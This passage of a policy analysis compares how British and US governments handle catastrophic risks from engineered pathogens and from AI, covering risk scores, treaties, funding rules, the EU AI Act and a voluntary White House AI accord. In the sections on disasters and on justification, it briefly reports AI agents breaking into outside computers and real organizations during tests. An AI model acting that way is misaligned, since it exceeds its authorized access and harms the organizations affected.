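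Khlaaf's objection is right about extinction, but it would also rule out several risks that British officials already score, such as large attacks that have never happened. A better objection is that a probability gains authority when a government publishes it. Readers would forget that the 1 per cent for engineered pathogens came from seven people. The Forecasting Research Institute itself has made a similar mistake. It asked its panel what share of members would later say that AI progress had been rapid, and at first reported the answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. Its *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected this after an outside reader complained, but a similar error in a cabinet paper might go uncorrected.

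Another objection is practical. Before the tournament began, some of its designers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing estimates that people can act on in this field, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. A minister who learns that the chance of extinction is 3 per cent still does not know what would lower it. Asking experts directly what to do is not enough either. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but that answer combines a judgement about danger with one about what is worth giving up to avoid it.

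Williams proposes asking experts to estimate the risk under different policies. The 2025 study of AI and epidemics did this for mandatory DNA checks and protected models. If experts exaggerate the risk with and without a safeguard by the same factor, the ratio between the two estimates is still correct, and that ratio is what a department needs to compare safeguards. The ratio would not help if the experts were wrong about whether the safeguards work, but a government can investigate that without waiting for a catastrophe.

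## Why governments have acted differently on AI and on biology

Governments acted on dangerous biology without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. They signed a treaty against biological weapons, restricted who may hold certain pathogens, and made health ministries responsible for preparing for epidemics. On AI, the European Union and a few US states have passed binding rules, but the British government and the US federal government rely mostly on companies' cooperation. The difference is real but smaller than it looks, because several of the biological rules have large gaps.

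### Treaties, funding bans and voluntary checks in biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined. However, it has no inspectors, unlike the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme for years after signing. Diplomats worked on an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the convention's annual budget of 1.4 million dollars was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

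Recent efforts to strengthen the treaty are modest. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) reports that Britain has paid for an electronic system for members' annual declarations and wants a mechanism for reviewing new science. Both would do more to help honest members than to detect cheating.

National laws are stricter. American laboratories that hold listed pathogens must register with the government, and the FBI screens their staff. British laboratories must notify the Home Office, and the police can inspect their security.

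The United States also restricts some experiments through funding. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", one day before a Biden-era oversight policy was due to take effect. He gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that can make an experiment ineligible for federal money, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or re-creating an extinct one. To be ineligible, the experiment must also be capable of seriously harming society.

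Scientists who find that their work may have crossed this line must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report it, they can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. A new independent body will review borderline proposals, and it may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that the rules do not apply to them. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their own detailed instructions. The suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 continues until those instructions and the review body are in place.

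Screening of synthetic DNA orders is patchier. The American rule of November 2026 covers only buyers with federal life sciences funding. British guidance is voluntary, although the UK Government has kept the option of making it law.

Britain has done more on preparation. It has committed roughly £1 billion to pandemic preparedness and £1.83 billion to biosecurity centres. It has also appointed a lead minister for biosecurity and set up a dedicated unit in the Cabinet Office. Its strategy has 15 intended outcomes, each assigned to at least one department or agency. The Ministry of Defence, for instance, is responsible for tracing the origin of microbes, and the Home Office for biological security at the border.

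### Tests, state laws and a voluntary accord for AI

Britain's main contribution on AI is testing. In April 2023 the government launched a taskforce with £100 million, which later became the AI Security Institute. The institute has reported funding of about £66 million a year. Congress allowed its American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. Britain spends more than £1.5 billion a year on biological security, over twenty times the institute's budget. The comparison is rough, because Britain would need to spend much of that even if nobody ever engineered a pathogen. The institute also needs companies' agreement to test their models before release.

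The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can order a model off the European market. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code of practice that accompanies the law lists loss of control as one of them.

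California passed a law in 2025 that makes large AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

The US federal government has preferred voluntary measures for AI. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

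After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also "will aim to" have a board committee at each company review compliance by 31 January.

The same administration issued the pathogen policy and the AI accord within about ten weeks of each other, which makes them a useful comparison.

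| Question | Pathogen policy, July 2026 | AI accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Scientists, institutions and agencies involved in federally funded life sciences | Six companies that chose to sign |
| What is off limits? | Federal money for experiments likely to make a pathogen more dangerous | Nothing specific; companies promise controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
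| Who checks? | The institution, the funding agency and an independent federal review body | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a committee of its board |
| What is the penalty? | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and possible legal penalties | None; Trump called the accord "morally binding" |

A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), criticized earlier rules on pathogens and synthetic DNA because they "rely on self-reporting". Sixteen months later, Trump praised the AI companies' "tremendous self-policing". The two approaches differ less than these quotes suggest, because scientists still make the first judgement about their own work under the July policy. But a scientist who gets it wrong can lose five years of funding, while a company that breaks the AI accord faces only embarrassment.

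The administration may go further. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton said the group was considering mandatory incident reports from AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, is separately investigating several AI companies.

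The United States and China have also begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the first meeting would take place by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would compare ways of testing models before release and had agreed to alert each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

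### Disasters and the evidence they leave

The most obvious explanation for the difference is that diseases have killed millions of people and AI has not. If disasters drive policy, strict rules should usually come after harm.

Governments have often strengthened biosecurity after an incident. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens the following June. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory. The US government paused gain-of-function funding that October. Pat McFadden, then the responsible British minister, called Covid-19 a "global wake-up call" in his foreword to the UK Government's 2025 report on its biosecurity strategy.

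But the size of a disaster does not predict the strength of the response. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people and led to a new American law within months, while Covid-19 killed millions and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Governments negotiated that convention without any recent biological attack to prompt them. In 1974, scientists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and the US government issued safety guidelines two years later, although nobody had been harmed.

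AI policy in 2023 is an even clearer exception. In nine months Britain set up its taskforce and hosted the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and European negotiators agreed on the AI Act. No AI disaster had happened, but by then millions of people had used ChatGPT and prominent researchers had publicly warned of extinction. A vivid demonstration and a credible warning can apparently have some of the same effect on governments as a disaster, at least for a while.

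Lack of precedent cannot fully explain the difference either, because an engineered pandemic is as unprecedented as a catastrophic loss of control of AI. But natural pandemics have occurred, and measures against them also give some protection against an engineered virus.

In 2026 AI began to cause incidents of its own, when agents broke into outside computers during tests. Baker Botts links the increased pressure from federal agencies to those breaches, and Clayton cited another incident when he argued for reporting rules. This gives some support to the view that governments respond to harm. So far the federal response has been only an investigation, a task force and a voluntary accord, but the pathogen rules also took more than six months.

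### Who already had the job

Governments handle epidemics through ministries that would exist anyway. In the year to July 2026, British officials dealt with a meningitis outbreak in Kent and evacuated more than 20 people after a hantavirus outbreak on the ship MV Hondius, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Small outbreaks like these keep doctors, laboratories and officials in practice for larger ones. They also mean that a finance ministry that cuts the budget for epidemics takes money from people who do visible work every year.

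AI has no comparable profession in government. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, research, industry and campaign groups met in the US Capitol to discuss advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that panellists thought the government's efforts were fragmented and that it lacked the capacity to respond to more autonomous systems. One proposal was a central office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the event, so the participants were probably more worried than officials in general. Their description of the government is easier to accept than their view of the danger, because it fits what happened a year later, when Trump gave the job to an intelligence chief who already had another post.

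The Federal Trade Commission's investigation also fits this explanation. The commission could act quickly because it already had investigators and broad legal powers over unfair or deceptive business practices. It did not need a new law that mentioned loss of control.

However, a department can be responsible for a risk and still fail to do the work. Britain's health department was responsible for pandemics for years before Covid-19, and the country still prepared for the wrong one. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence cut its own biosecurity centre in 2025. Governments can also assign responsibility for a new risk quickly. Britain had a working AI taskforce within months of deciding to create one. The shortage of AI specialists in other governments is therefore partly a result of earlier decisions not to hire them, and only partly a cause of inaction.

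### Who pays for the work

Universities and public institutes do much of the research on dangerous pathogens, and they need grants. Private companies build the most advanced AI models with investors' money. A government can attach conditions to a grant without asking the legislature, but it usually needs a law to restrict what a company does with its own funds.

Privately funded laboratories in the United States do some of the same biological research as federally funded ones. If the funding matters more than the subject, we would expect the government to treat a private virus laboratory much as it treats an AI company, and it largely does. The U.S. Government bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent checks. It accepts in a footnote that stopping all such research would require further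 legislation.

Trump's original order shows how hard that step is. *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy for privately funded research, including checks on DNA orders, and directed them to propose laws where they lacked authority. The deadline passed at the start of November 2025, and in July 2026 the government was still promising that a working group would explore the options.

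The government has some leverage beyond its own grants. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must report its privately funded dangerous research every year, and one that ignores the advice may find it harder to win federal funding later. Officials could use contracts with AI companies in a similar way, since the government is a large customer. Funding therefore explains why a ban was easy for biology, but not why officials have used their leverage over AI so little.

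The main evidence against this explanation is that the European Union and California both passed laws that regulate private developers regardless of who pays for the model. In 2023 Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make AI companies report to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025. So the federal government had found a way to compel private developers and then chose to give it up. Funding strongly affects how easily a president can act without Congress, but it does not determine whether he wants to act.

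### Commercial value and rivalry with China

Some explanations for why governments have treated AI and biology differently start with what a country would lose by regulating each. If commercial and military value discourage regulation, activities with little of either are likely to face the strictest rules.

Biology follows this pattern fairly closely. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for them and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Gain-of-function experiments lead to few commercial products, and the US government has stopped funding the most dangerous ones. DNA synthesis is a business, and Britain's checks on it are voluntary. Computational design of biological agents may be the most valuable, and the July policy mostly exempts it. The White House will have an interagency group monitor the combination of AI and biology,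 but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous projects.

Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that he opposed any global regulation of AI and did not want to do anything that might destroy its enormous potential, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He also accepted that AI had some bad elements, which people would have to manage carefully.

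Governments heavily regulate many valuable industries, including medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Chemical companies accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Commercial value seems to make governments demand more evidence before they regulate, without preventing them from regulating. It may also give companies a reason to want regulation, since a crash or a poisoning reduces sales across the industry.

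Rivalry with China gives the American government another reason for caution about regulating AI. The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the country's lead. Bessent later called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If rivalry were decisive, places with the most to lose from slower AI development would regulate it least. The European Union, which has few leading developers, fits this prediction, but California has regulated AI even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

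In biology, the same rivalry has led to more restrictions. The July policy prohibits federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" because American officials do not want to pay for a rival's dangerous experiments. With AI, they worry about slowing down American companies. Whether rivalry leads to more or fewer restrictions depends on which of these concerns a particular rule raises.

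Rivals can also agree when both expect to benefit. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and China signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risks in 2023. According to Bessent, Trump and President Xi agreed on 19 November 2026, the day Trump rejected global regulation, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

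Neither report quotes a written agreement or describes any way to check compliance. In that respect the understanding is weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention, which at least has a text. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Despite their rivalry, the two governments are evidently willing to make promises, but not yet to accept inspections.

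### Disagreement among experts

Experts disagree about AI more publicly than they do about pandemics, and almost no one doubts that there will be another pandemic. A minister who hears from some experts that loss of control of AI is implausible, and from others that it is likely to end humanity, may decide to wait.

However, biology experts are just as divided about the extreme risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the biology experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Virologists have also argued over gain-of-function research since at least 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets. Some thought the work was essential for preparing vaccines, while others thought it could cause a pandemic. Although the scientists never reached agreement, the US government paused funding for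 such research in 2014, resumed it in 2017 and ended it for the most dangerous work in 2025.

People can agree on how to respond to a danger even if they disagree about when it will arrive. Participants at the forum in the US Capitol had very different expectations of when artificial general intelligence might appear, if ever. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they still broadly supported "no-regrets" measures, which would be useful under most forecasts. Examples include government testing, exercises that simulate a loss of control, and channels for companies to report incidents.

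Governments may use disagreement among experts more to justify their decisions than to make them. A government can cite the worried experts if it wants to act and the less worried ones if it does not. This would explain how American policy on AI changed so much in January 2025 even though opinion among researchers had not.

### A score, an owner and a plan

In Britain, the department responsible for a scored emergency must ensure that response and recovery plans exist. The Cabinet Office lists pandemics among the severe risks for which it develops plans from the classified assessment, and it has held the country's largest pandemic exercise. The same document lists AI under "longer term challenges". The text covers deepfakes, cyber attacks, jobs and trust, and officials promise to "continue to explore" what these risks could mean. This is roughly what one would expect if an unscored, chronic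 risk gets less practical attention.

There are three reasons not to put too much weight on the form of the assessment as an explanation. Antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections, is also a chronic risk in the British system, yet it has a five-year national action plan with specific commitments. AI has no score, but it has a responsible department and a well-funded testing institute. The United States does not base its policy on a register like Britain's, yet it treats AI and biology even more differently.

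The scoring system determines whether hospitals, councils and power companies rehearse for an event, but it probably has little influence on whether a government regulates the people who might cause it. The lack of a score for loss of control over AI therefore helps to explain why Britain appears to have no public emergency plan for it, but not why Britain has no AI law.

### Which came first

If official assessments shaped policy, they would usually come before the main decisions. The dates suggest that they often come afterwards.

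| Subject | Before the assessment | Assessment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Britain | April 2023: £100 million taskforce; June: government announces the summit | October 2023: discussion papers on frontier AI | November 2023: summit; taskforce becomes an institute |
| Gain-of-function research in the United States | Summer 2014: laboratory accidents; October: funding pause | December 2015: Gryphon's draft study | December 2017: funding resumes with case-by-case review |
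| Global catastrophes in the United States | December 2022: Congress orders an assessment | October 2024: RAND's report | By October 2026: no sign of the required response strategy |
| Pandemics in Britain | 2005: national influenza plan | 2008: first public risk register | 2020: Covid-19; 2023: new biosecurity strategy; 2025: national exercise |

Ministers announced the taskforce and the summit months before the British papers on frontier AI appeared, so the papers could not have caused either. The papers did give the delegates a common description of the risks, which may have influenced how the policy worked.

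Gryphon's study probably had more influence because it came after the alarm but before the lasting rule. This may be the best realistic order, since officials rarely pay for a large study of something that does not yet worry them.

British pandemic planning is the strongest evidence against relying on assessments alone. Officials rated an influenza pandemic among the gravest risks in every national risk register from 2008, and a 2016 national exercise, Cygnus, showed that the country was not ready for a severe one. Yet the government appointed a lead minister and set up a dedicated unit and a new warning system only after Covid-19.

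Elections have also changed policy faster than evidence has. RAND published its assessment five days before Trump won the 2024 election. He revoked Biden's AI order less than three months later, although no official study had found the danger to be smaller. His 2025 order on pathogens also followed a change of president, without a new study on the scale of Gryphon's.

Assessments may still influence policy over longer periods. The National Academies in 2018 and the biotechnology commission in April 2025 both criticized the government's reliance on lists of dangerous organisms. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the July 2026 policy replaced a framework based on a limited list of pathogens with one based on the possible consequences of an experiment. This sequence does not prove that officials took the idea from those reports, but a worked-out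 alternative to the lists already existed when a president demanded a new policy.

### What the government asked the public

Public opinion might explain some of the difference, because voters remember lockdowns and have never lived through an AI catastrophe. The *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2026), the British government's main survey on emergencies, cannot show whether this is so because its questionnaire does not cover an AI emergency. It covers 15 other kinds, including pandemics, wildfires, war, rioting and cyber attacks on infrastructure.

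The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) shows growing concern about disease. Among 10,791 adults questioned between February and May 2026, 60 per cent expected a large outbreak or pandemic to affect them personally to a large or very large extent if it reached their area, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. Only war scored higher, at 68 per cent. Answers also rose for floods, heat and cold, so the increase is little evidence of a change specific to pandemics.

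Two other answers in the same survey bear indirectly on AI. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that it was important to prepare for unlikely emergencies, and 82 per cent wanted the national government to take full or a large amount of responsibility for preparing. Ministers therefore cannot easily claim public support for leaving out a danger because it is improbable. It is less clear whether people would give the same answers if preparing for AI meant higher taxes or slower services.

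Other official surveys do cover AI. DSIT includes it in a survey about science and technology, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked about perceptions of it in June 2026. ONS (2026) also reports that since October 2022 people have most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues. Neither pandemics nor AI is among these, so public pressure is unlikely to be the main reason for action on either.

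Officials ask the public about AI as a technology and about pandemics as emergencies, so their opinion surveys repeat the division in the risk register. They could find out how people compare the two risks by adding one line to the 2027 questionnaire.

### Whether the difference is justified

People who think the difference is reasonable can point out that governments know what to do about disease. Vaccines, testing and hospital capacity have all saved lives, and officials can estimate how many more they might save. Nobody has established which safeguards would work against an AI system much more capable than today's. A law passed too early could set the wrong threshold and then prove hard to change. Even in biology, officials are still rewriting the definition of a dangerous experiment after more than a decade of argument. Slower AI development would also have drawbacks, including for health,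 since the British government hopes AI will help it detect and treat new diseases.

Critics reply that governments do not apply this standard consistently. No engineered pathogen has ever caused a pandemic, yet American scientists can lose five years of funding over an experiment that might produce a pathogen capable of causing one. AI agents have already broken into real organizations, and their developers face no comparable federal penalty. Many of the experts in the previous section also rated AI as more likely than engineered disease to cause extinction. Waiting for better evidence could be especially dangerous with AI, because a company can release a new model to millions of people long before a legislature finishes debating it.

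Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different measures. There is a good case for caution about detailed technical rules and large spending on emergency response, because a government could easily forbid the wrong thing or waste money. The case is much weaker for incident reports, independent audits and exercises, which cost little compared with either technology's budget and produce the evidence that the cautious side says is missing.

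The same reasoning applies to privately funded research on pathogens. Research on a virus that the government considers too dangerous to fund is no safer when someone else pays for it. The US government has less information about private pathogen research than about the research it funds, and less about AI than about either. On this view, Clayton's proposal for mandatory AI incident reports is sensible even for someone who doubts that AI could ever cause a catastrophe, and Congress would have good reason to require similar reports from private laboratories.
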